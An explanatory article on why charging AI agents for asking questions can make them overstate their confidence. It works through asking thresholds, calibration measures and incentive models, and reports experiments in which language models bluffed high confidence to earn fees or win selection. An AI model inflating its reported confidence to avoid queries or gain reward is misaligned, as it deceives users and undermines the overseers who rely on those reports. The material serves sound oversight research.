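# How penalties on asking for help affect the confidence an AI agent reports

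## When should an agent ask, and what is its stated confidence for?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, search records or send messages on someone's behalf. Most agents can also stop and ask that person a question. Each question takes up the person's time, which gives developers a reason to train agents to ask less. Agents can also state how confident they are in their next action, and in some systems a low figure automatically triggers a question. In those systems, training that discourages questions could teach an agent to state higher figures even though it knows no more than before. When that would happen, and when it would do harm, depends on when a question is worth asking and how the stated figure is used.

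*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent building a daily sales report. Nobody has told it which time zone defines a business day, so it pauses and asks. Guessing would be quicker, but a wrong guess would put some sales under the wrong date every day. The agent might also find the answer itself in the project's tests or in records of earlier work. Meanwhile, a second agent working on an online checkout needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, and the same person has to answer both agents.

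A *query* is a request for an answer or a decision from a human before the agent acts. The *mentor* is the human who receives it, or an expert system standing in for one. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators plant 1,131 problems that call for a query in 300 programming and database tasks. Of these, 42% are missing facts, such as the value a parser should fall back on when it fails. Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

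Agents also commonly ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops are to request approval before acting.

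### The asking rule

Let a right action be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Write p for the agent's *belief*, the probability of being right that its own information supports. An agent that acts alone can expect to score p. An agent that asks pays a *query cost* c whatever the answer turns out to be, and the mentor is right with probability q, so it can expect q − c. Asking is the better choice when

p < q − c.

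The right-hand side of this rule is the *threshold*, τ, the confidence below which the agent should ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against this rule, with c split into a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting.

With a mentor who is always right (q = 1) and a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the agent with the sales report notices that the company's other reports use head-office time, and so puts the probability that its guess is right at 0.7. Acting on the guess has an expected value of 0.7 and asking has an expected value of 0.8, so it should ask. If it then finds a test file that raises its belief to 0.9, asking would be worse than acting by 0.1. A less reliable mentor lowers the threshold, to 0.7 if q = 0.9 and the penalty is the same. If the penalty is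 greater than q, acting on the guess is always better than asking.

Decision theorists call the expected gain from having the mentor's answer before acting the *value of information*. In this simple case it is q − p, or zero if the agent is already at least as reliable as the mentor, and under the rule, the agent asks when that value exceeds the penalty for asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. This definition accounts for stakes. In the paper's experiments, a correct guess in an animal-guessing game earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10, so the same increase in the chance of being right justifies accepting a much larger penalty in the medical task.

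Other papers measure the cost of asking relative to the cost of a mistake and reach the same threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets it at 1 minus the ratio of the human's labor cost to the cost of an error, so if an error costs five times as much as a query, the threshold is again 0.8. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can hand its task to a larger one and derives a threshold of q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of the handover and L the loss from a wrong answer. Dividing the query cost by the cost of an error turns either formula into the one above.

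A mentor's answer can also be useless without being wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a robot that has failed at a task and must choose between repairing on its own diagnosis and asking a person. The right repair carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, says something unhelpful 15% of the time and misleads the robot 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Asking is better when the chance is below about 59%. That threshold rises to 82% if a question adds a loss of 1 and falls to 24% if it adds 6. If a question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

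The same study shows why p has to be the agent's own probability. In the simulation, a classifier that read the robot's force sensors identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, while no method that used only camera images got above 55%. An agent that receives only the images should therefore be quick to ask about a failed grasp, even though the sensors in the robot's wrist have recorded data that could identify the cause.

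The rule simplifies the choice by treating it as one decision at one moment, whereas an agent that continues for another step may find evidence that makes the query unnecessary. Shaikh includes this possibility in the threshold. However, Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because the human can answer while the work continues. Their model also separates three things that c combines: the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. Refinements like these change where the threshold lies but not the basic comparison.

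### Belief, report and threshold

An overseer cannot observe p directly, but may get the agent's *reported confidence*, r, which is its stated probability of being right. An honest and self-aware agent reports r = p, but nothing guarantees this. The number of queries also depends on the threshold. Belief, report and threshold can each change independently, and a change in any one of them alone can lower the query rate.

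The agent from the earlier example has a belief of 0.7, and the system sends a query whenever reported confidence is below 0.8, so the agent asks if it reports honestly. The query could disappear in three ways. First, the agent could learn to search the issue history before reporting and find the time zone there, raising both its belief and its report to 0.95. This is the learning people hope for when an agent asks less, and it removes most of the risk of error. Second, the agent could learn nothing about time zones and merely report 0.85. The expected score then drops from 0.8 to 0.7, because the agent acts on a guess it should have checked. Third, belief and report could both stay at 0.7 while somebody lowers the threshold to 0.6. That is a sensible adjustment if the mentor has become busier and a query now warrants a penalty of 0.4. If the right penalty is still 0.2, the expected score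 drops by the same 0.1 as with the inflated report.

A log of queries would look identical in all three cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju formalize part of this by showing that an agent whose estimates are too high by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 and has a threshold of 0.8 makes the same queries as one that reports honestly and has a threshold of 0.7. Across the eight language models they tested, self-estimated accuracy and the threshold implied by behavior were largely independent, so one cannot infer either from the other.

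Accuracy helps to tell the cases apart. At Anthropic, average human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled. Real learning would produce roughly this pattern. However, this is weak evidence about how often the agent asks questions, because people can intervene without being asked, and both the product and its users' habits were changing over those months.

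Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether language models contain anything that corresponds to a belief and a separate threshold. They studied models that could decline to answer, a decision with the same structure as asking. They first gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and measured confidence both from the probability the model gave to its chosen answer and from a verbal rating collected in a separate pass. When they then offered the option, the models were more likely to decline questions on which their confidence had been low. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activations associated with confidence. The model declined less when they raised confidence and more when they lowered it. Finally, they told the models what threshold to apply, and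 how often the models declined changed as the threshold varied.

These results support treating confidence and threshold as separate parts of the decision, but they also complicate the idea of a single belief. The verbal rating helped predict when a model would decline even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities, although it was a worse guide than those probabilities to which answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues regard both measures as partial readings of a richer internal state. So p is an idealization, and any experiment has to use a measurable substitute for it.

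### Who or what reads the report

Systems connect an agent's stated confidence to its requests for help in one of two ways, and most of the argument about penalties depends on which one a system uses.

In one arrangement, an outside rule uses the agent's stated confidence to decide whether to ask for help. Dong and colleagues include such a system among their comparisons. The agent states its confidence in its best available action, and the system keeps asking questions while that confidence is below a threshold the developer has tuned by hand. In a version by You and colleagues, the rule compares a model's stated confidence, after a statistical correction, with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for consulting the expert, and then picks either the model's answer or the expert's. The agent influences the decision only through the confidence it reports. Whoever runs the rule can also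 change the threshold without changing the agent. Wang, Liu and Wang mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when the company is short of people.

In the other arrangement, asking is an action the agent chooses, like running a test or editing a file. Trinh and colleagues give their agents a tool called ask_human() and let them decide when to call it. In the main experiment of You and colleagues, the model replies with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer a question, or with 5 to consult the expert. Any stated confidence is a separate output. You and colleagues measure confidence in a different prompt that mentions neither the expert nor the penalty for consulting it, so neither can affect the stated confidence.

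This difference matters once asking is penalized. If an outside rule decides when the agent asks, the agent can avoid the penalty only by reporting higher confidence. An agent that decides for itself can just not ask, so the penalty may not change how honest its stated confidence is. Some designs fall in between. In the last phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence in it, and then decline if the rating was below a given threshold, so each model applied the rule to its own report.

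### Measuring reported confidence

An agent's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the agent is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

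*Discrimination* is how reliably confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. A common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

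The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Three agents give the same answers to 20 questions and differ only in the confidence they state. They get 9 of the 10 easy questions right and 3 of the 10 hard ones. The last two columns apply the asking rule with a perfect mentor and a penalty of 0.2 per query, which sets the threshold at 0.8.

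| Agent | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Queries | Average score after queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Informative | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Inflated | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

The flat agent has a perfect ECE, but its reports are useless for deciding which questions to ask about. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error but cannot separate right answers from wrong. The inflated agent ranks its answers as well as the informative one does, but it never asks and gets the worst score. An overseer who knew about the inflation could fix this by raising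 the threshold to 0.9, and the two agents would then ask about the same ten questions. No threshold can fix the flat agent, because its confidence is the same on every question.

Real confidence signals show the same gap between the measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with a signal based on the consistency of their behavior and another based on their internal states. The three had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. But resolution, the component of the Brier score that reflects discrimination, was more than twice as high for the behavioral signal as for stated confidence. The ECE comparison pooled somewhat different questions for each signal, so the similar ECEs call for some caution.

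The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. An agent that is right with probability p and reports r has an expected score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 0.85 worsens it to 0.2325. An agent that optimizes only its Brier score therefore has no reason to report more or less confidence than it has. This no longer holds once the report also determines whether the agent is penalized for a query.

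### How the training works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs that earn more reward become more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they sample the language model's outputs, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimize the language model. The reward is a learned estimate of what people like, which may differ from what is true.

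*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. An output that passes earns a fixed reward, and any other output earns nothing. This works where a program can check for success, as with the answer to a mathematics problem. The basic form of the reward does not depend on stated confidence, so a right answer earns the same at 60% as at 99%, even if it was a lucky guess.

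*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which uses rewards to update a model. The rewards can be learned or come from automatic checks. The model attempts each task several times (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. If two attempts out of four earn 1 and the others earn 0, the adjusted values are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rewards.

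## Why would a charge for asking make an agent overstate its confidence?

An agent rewarded only by its Brier score does best by reporting its belief. Now suppose the reward also includes the task's result and a charge for each query, and an outside rule sends a query whenever reported confidence is below a threshold. The report then affects the reward through both its accuracy and any query it triggers. Whether the agent still does best by reporting its belief depends mainly on how its charge compares with the burden the query places on the overseer.

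### The agent's cost and the overseer's cost

The earlier example had a mentor who is always right and a query cost of 0.2, which put the threshold at 0.8. Take that 0.2 as the overseer's cost, and let k be the agent's cost, meaning the reward the agent loses by asking. Leave the Brier score aside for the moment. The agent acts alone if it reports at least 0.8 and asks if it reports less. By the asking rule, acting alone is better for it whenever

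p > 1 − k.

With k = 0.2, the agent and the overseer want a query in exactly the same cases. An honest report always leads to the decision that is best for the agent, so no other report can improve on it.

Now let k = 0.5. A developer might choose this value to prevent pointless questions, or it might emerge from the ratings of users who dislike interruptions. The agent now prefers to act alone whenever its belief is above 0.5, while the overseer still wants it to ask whenever its belief is below 0.8, so their interests conflict between those two values. The agent with the sales report, whose belief is 0.7, gets 0.5 for reporting honestly and 0.7 for claiming 0.8 or more. The overseer loses 0.1 from that claim, as in the earlier case of the inflated report.

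An agent gains by overstating its confidence when the charge is higher than the overseer's cost, but by understating it when the charge is lower. With k = 0.1, for example, the agent would like to ask at any belief below 0.9, so at beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 it gains by reporting just under 0.8. Abolishing the charge would not produce honest reports either, because an agent with any belief short of certainty would then gain from a query.

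The two costs can differ even if the charge isn't too high, because the ratio matters, as in the formulas that divide the cost of a query by the cost of an error. Suppose a query really costs 0.5 and an error really costs 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8. If the training reward charges correctly for the query but deducts only 1 for an error, the agent's ratio is 0.5. The agent then has the same reason to overstate its confidence as one whose charge is too high.

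A cautious threshold can also make an agent overstate its confidence. Suppose both costs are 0.2, but the overseer adds a safety margin and sends a query whenever the agent reports confidence below 0.95. An agent whose actual confidence is between 0.8 and 0.95 then gains by reporting at least 0.95. In general, the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence when it falls between the level at which the agent is indifferent about asking and the overseer's threshold.

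### Adding a penalty for inaccurate reports

In this model, every report on the same side of the threshold earns the same reward, so the agent does equally well by reporting 0.99 or 0.81. Suppose the developer adds a Brier penalty with weight η. This subtracts from the reward η times the squared difference between the agent's report and the outcome of its own guess, whether or not the agent sends a query. As the earlier calculation showed, reporting r when the agent's belief is p raises the average penalty by η(r − p)².

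An agent that wants to avoid a query will now exaggerate no more than it has to, so it reports exactly 0.8. With k = 0.5, it gains p − 0.5 by avoiding the query and loses η(0.8 − p)² through the less accurate report. Inflation pays when

p − 0.5 > η(0.8 − p)².

In the earlier example, an agent with a belief of 0.7 gains 0.2 by inflating its confidence. It loses 0.01 at η = 1 and 0.1 at η = 10, so it still does better by inflating. At η = 100 it loses 1, so it does better by reporting its true belief. But at the same weight, an agent with a belief of 0.78 would gain 0.28 and lose only 0.04, so it would still do better by inflating.

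Solving for the belief at which the two sides are equal gives the lower end of the inflated range, which is 0.8 − x, where

x = (√(1 + 1.2η) − 1) / 2η.

The table shows the result for several weights. The last two columns assume that the agent's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each belief matches how often the agent is right.

| Weight of the Brier penalty (η) | Beliefs the agent inflates | Accuracy of the agent's guesses in that range | Overseer's average score |
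|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 65% | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 68% | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 73% | 0.812 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 78% | 0.819 |
| Honest reports | none | – | 0.820 |

An overseer who ignored the reports and always asked would score 0.800. Acting on the reports is therefore worse than ignoring them when there is no penalty or the penalty has a weight of 1, but a weight of 10 makes them worth using again.

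No finite weight removes the inflation, and the range narrows slowly. Making it ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times the weight. Even at η = 10,000, the agent still gains by inflating beliefs between about 0.795 and 0.8. But the harm shrinks faster than the range, because the remaining false reports come from cases where acting and asking are almost equally good. At a weight of 100, the overseer loses only about 0.001 per task compared with honest reports. A developer might well accept that loss, but with a weight that large, the task itself, worth 1, becomes a small part of what the agent learns from.

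Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this result. In their setting, several agents offer contributions to a shared task and a platform selects the ones with the highest reported confidence. Suppose an agent would miss selection if it reported its belief, would be selected if it added d to that report, and values selection at b. Under a Brier penalty of weight η, the exaggeration pays whenever

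b > ηd².

For any positive benefit and any finite weight, this holds in cases close enough to the cutoff. The query example fits the same formula if "selection" means permission to act without asking. The benefit b is then p − 0.5, or nearly 0.3 for a belief just below the threshold.

The agent gets the whole benefit once its report reaches the cutoff, while the penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the distance between the report and the agent's true probability of success. An agent half as far from the cutoff therefore incurs a quarter of the penalty for the same benefit. Replacing the Brier score with another smooth proper scoring rule would not help. Every such rule gives the honest report the best expected score, and a smooth curve is almost flat near its best point, so a slight exaggeration barely worsens the expected score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and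 Tarkoma, 2026) sets up the oversight problem in these more general terms. The agent has a true probability of success, an approval rule depends on the probability it reports, and an accuracy weight sets the penalty for each unit of miscalibration. The Brier score's squared error is one case of the loss the paper uses.

### Answers that forbid something

In the calculations above, the agent loses only the charge by asking. But a mentor may also rule out what the agent was about to do. Suppose the agent with the sales report plans to correct a year of old reports by running a heavy job on the company's main database. A mentor who hears about the time zone problem might tell it to leave the old reports alone, or to wait until the weekend. If the training reward depends only on finished work, and not on whether the job slows the database for everyone else, such an answer lowers the agent's reward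 even when it is excellent advice.

Say that a veto lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.6, and that the agent expects one half of the time. If the price of a query is 0.2, the agent's full cost of asking is

0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5.

k is the same as before, so the agent has the same reason to inflate beliefs between 0.5 and 0.8. The developer may have chosen the charge of 0.2 because it matches the cost of the mentor's time, and would see nothing wrong with it. To bring the agent's total loss from asking back down to 0.2, the developer would have to set the charge at −0.1, which means rewarding the agent 0.1 for every question.

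A uniform payment would still be wrong in most cases, because the chance of a veto varies. At the original charge of 0.2, an agent that expects a veto one time in ten expects to lose 0.26 in total by asking, so it gains by inflating a belief only if that belief is above 0.74. If it expects a veto nine times in ten, it expects to lose 0.74 and gains by inflating any belief above 0.26. The incentive to overstate is therefore strongest when the agent most expects the mentor to stop it, which is also when the overseer most needs the agent to ask.

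A Brier penalty offers limited protection here because it compares the agent's reported confidence with whether the action succeeded, and a forbidden action can succeed by the standard used for the reward. For example, an agent may be right to report 95% confidence that its database job will finish. That report triggers no query, but it leaves out the reason the mentor would have objected.

How much of the loss from a veto is hidden depends on whether the mentor is right to object. If the objection is sound, only the agent loses the 0.6. If the mentor forbids a harmless action out of excessive caution, the overseer also loses useful work and should count that loss when setting the threshold. The gap between the agent's loss and the overseer's is then smaller than it appears from the agent's reward.

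### Experts who care about the decision

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that a forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or in a rented banquet hall, and will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. If the threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%, he can get the kickback by reporting a chance just above 50%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can report it truthfully and still get the kickback, because the mayor will already rent the hall.

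An agent that is penalized too heavily for queries is in the same position as the forecaster: it has a stake in what happens after its report, and its benefit jumps at the point where the decision changes. Boutilier shows that the decision-maker can make the expert report honestly again with a payment that cancels the expert's stake (see the section below on how to reward honest reports).

Without any score or payment, the report is what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals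 and tells the receiver only which interval contains the true one. Under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences become more similar.

In a standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the sender always wants an action 0.05 higher than the receiver does. Even this small disagreement limits the sender to three useful messages, roughly "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47".

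When k = 0.5, the agent's claims of high confidence can become useless. Without a Brier penalty, the agent will claim high confidence whenever its belief is above 0.5. If its beliefs are spread evenly, the average belief behind such a claim is 0.75. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so an overseer who understood this would want to ask anyway. With k = 0.35, the agent would claim high confidence only when its belief was above 0.65. The average would then be 0.825, and the overseer could reasonably let the agent act, but would learn only which side of 0.65 the belief was on.

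With a Brier penalty, an agent's report directly affects its score, which brings the problem closer to the one in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008). Kartik's sender loses more by telling a bigger lie, perhaps because of random checks or the work of falsifying records. In the equilibria he studies, almost every sender still exaggerates, and the senders with the most favorable information cluster at the highest messages, however large the losses from lying are. As those losses become very large, the exaggeration nearly disappears. The receiver expects inflated claims and discounts them, so she is not fooled on average. An honest sender would do worse, because the receiver would discount the honest claim too. Kartik mentions stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations of a company's shares when their firms have business ties to it.

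A fixed rule in a training system treats a report of 0.8 as a belief of 0.8, but the overseer could correct for exaggeration by raising the threshold. With η = 10 and k = 0.5, the right threshold is about 0.97. An agent with a belief of exactly 0.8 would gain 0.3 by claiming 0.97 and lose about the same amount in Brier penalty, so exaggerating would benefit the agent only if its belief were above 0.8. Queries would then go out in exactly the cases the overseer wants, even though the agent would report 0.97 for every belief between 0.8 and 0.97.

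That repair requires the overseer to know everything the agent loses by asking, including any loss from vetoes. The penalty must also be fairly heavy. With a weight below 7.5, the threshold would have to be above 1, the highest confidence an agent can report. In the earlier invented example of the inflated agent, a higher threshold restored good decisions because the agent's exaggeration stayed the same. An agent that adjusts its reports to the threshold is harder to correct.

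### A model that earns a fee when the user trusts it

Language models might not respond to incentives like these even if they would profit from doing so. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied this in *The Confidence Game*, using a game about delegation. A user has a task worth 1 if completed. She can do it herself, which takes effort worth 0.5 and always works, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. In the version used for their experiment, the agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it has and sends the user a report of high or low confidence. The user does not see the difficulty. If she did, she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, because delegating is better than doing the task herself only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

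The agent gets the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. A low report therefore tends to leave it 0.1 worse off, much as a query leaves an agent worse off by the amount of the charge. No one scores the reports for accuracy. The agent's reputation restrains it, because the game has two rounds and the user decides again in the second. At the start, she does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is capable. She learns how a task turned out only if she delegated it.

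Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent does not report honestly in either round of any equilibrium whose last round could not be better for both players. In the second round, the agent has no future business to protect. For the first round, suppose the user expected even strategic agents to be honest. She would then learn nothing about an agent's honesty from a failure after a high report, since an agent with an 85% chance of success still fails 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence and collect its fee. If it failed, the user would blame bad luck, and the agent would avoid the suspicion that was supposed to punish lying.

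Reputation can still reduce the lying. If the user would stop trusting the agent after one failure, and the agent gives enough weight to the second fee, then in equilibrium it bluffs on some hard tasks and admits low confidence on others. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always bluffs. In other equilibria, the agent sometimes reports low confidence on an easy task, but only when the user thinks that most agents are strategic. A low report can protect the agent's reputation because it can't fail at a task that the user does herself.

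The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 100 situations that differed in what the user believed about the agent and in how much the first fee counted relative to the second. They told the model its true chance of success each time, so a false report could not come from the model misjudging its own ability. Across 3,999 valid responses, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where it had been told its chance was 15%, and on 98% of the easy ones.

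The model lied less often than it would have under the equilibrium strategy. In 16 of the situations, that strategy was to bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on only 72% of them. It underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report, which helps explain why. In cases where she was certain to delegate, the model's payoff estimates implied a 68% chance on average. Its choices were otherwise consistent with its estimates. When they gave one report a higher payoff than the other, it sent that report 95% of the time.

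The 56% figure depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues compared five versions, and the rate ranged from 56% to 86%. Their main experiment used the version with the lowest rate. All the situations cast the model as a dishonest player. The main prompt called it "STRATEGIC" in capital letters, explained that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability", and asked it to maximize its fees. The experiment shows that the model can work out when exaggerating would raise its fees and will exaggerate if a prompt encourages it to, but not how often it would do so without that encouragement.

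The researchers calculated from the measured reports that a user who took such an agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because she could trust high reports less but couldn't tell which were false. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, an assumption the researchers did not test.

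In a further experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, once in an ordinary prompt and once inside the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Ordinary prompt | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
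| Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a fall in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The fall persisted when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the game. The whole increase therefore can't be treated as strategic exaggeration.

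The fourth row of the table, a simple measure of discrimination, fell by half. This matters more to an overseer, because a threshold cannot separate good guesses from bad ones when the agent reports certainty for both. On questions where the model's ordinary confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Its confidence reports also became coarser. In the game, 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% in the ordinary prompt, and more than half were exactly 1.

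### Agents that compete for selection

Zhou and colleagues compared an incentive with and without a Brier penalty on 200 web search queries, with six agents working on each query. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B and two on Qwen3-4B, both small models from Alibaba, and two ran on the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform forwarded the contributions of the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

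The researchers first fixed each agent's contribution, its supporting evidence and its initial confidence. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three conditions. In the first, a neutral condition, they just asked again. In the second, the agent received only a benefit for being selected. In the third, it received the same benefit and a Brier score for its report. None of the models had a tool for calculating which report would benefit it most.

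The neutral condition matters because a model may give a different number when asked the same question again. Compared with those neutral answers, the selection benefit alone raised reported confidence by 0.218 on average. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% reported enough to cross the cutoff, compared with none in the neutral condition. Adding the Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

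The direction of this effect matches the theory, in which a proper score reduces exaggeration near a cutoff without ending it, but its size is harder to interpret. Selection was worth 1 and the Brier penalty had a weight of 1, so by the formula b > ηd² any exaggeration smaller than 1 that secured selection would have brought a net gain. Yet almost half of the agents stayed below the cutoff. Like the model in the Confidence Game, they exaggerated less than their stated payoffs would justify. They may have misjudged those payoffs or had some tendency toward honest answers that the payoffs did not override, but the results do not show which.

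Making an agent's confidence more accurate does not remove the incentive to misreport it. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues started from confidence figures that the agents had revised together, which improved their Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198. For each revised figure, a program then picked the report with the highest expected payoff, using the same kind of selection benefit and Brier penalty as before. The chosen reports differed from the agents' revised confidence by 0.221 on average and led to the same selection as honest reports on only 2.5% of queries. Because a program chose these reports, the simulation does not show how models behave.

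In both experiments, the agent gained something when a user or a platform chose it, but it was not charged for a query. In the calculations, paying an agent when it is chosen creates the same incentive as charging it the same amount when it is passed over, because only the difference between the two outcomes affects which report is best. Models may respond differently to the two, however, and later experiments on asking show that some models largely ignore costs stated in a prompt.

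Both experiments also described the payoffs in a prompt instead of training the models on them. A model that reads about a fee has to infer that exaggerating its confidence would increase its payoff, and then choose to exaggerate. Training can produce exaggeration without either step. If a model's reports vary between attempts and the higher ones avoid a charge, training makes higher reports more likely.

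## Does training on human feedback already make models overconfident?

Researchers have studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to see whether the training made them overconfident. They measure confidence in two ways, which often give different results. The first uses the probability a model gives to each possible next *token*, the small unit of text it writes in. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. The second is the confidence the model states when asked.

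### The early findings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before RLHF, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. After RLHF, they looked badly calibrated, but setting the *temperature* to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. The temperature is a number that divides the logarithms of the probabilities, so any value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. On a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 95% into 76% and 99% into 86%.

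The success of such a simple fix suggests that RLHF had mostly pushed confidence toward the extremes. On two-option questions, changing the temperature cannot alter which of two answers has the higher confidence, so discrimination stays the same. The models resembled the inflated agent in the earlier invented example, whose confidence was too high but still ranked its answers well. However, this was a quick experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

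OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a similar change. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D with how often they were right. The two matched closely in the original model. OpenAI wrote that post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, "hurts calibration significantly". It did not publish the details of its post-training, so we can't tell which part caused this. But the model did as well on multiple-choice exam questions after post-training as before, and RLHF greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

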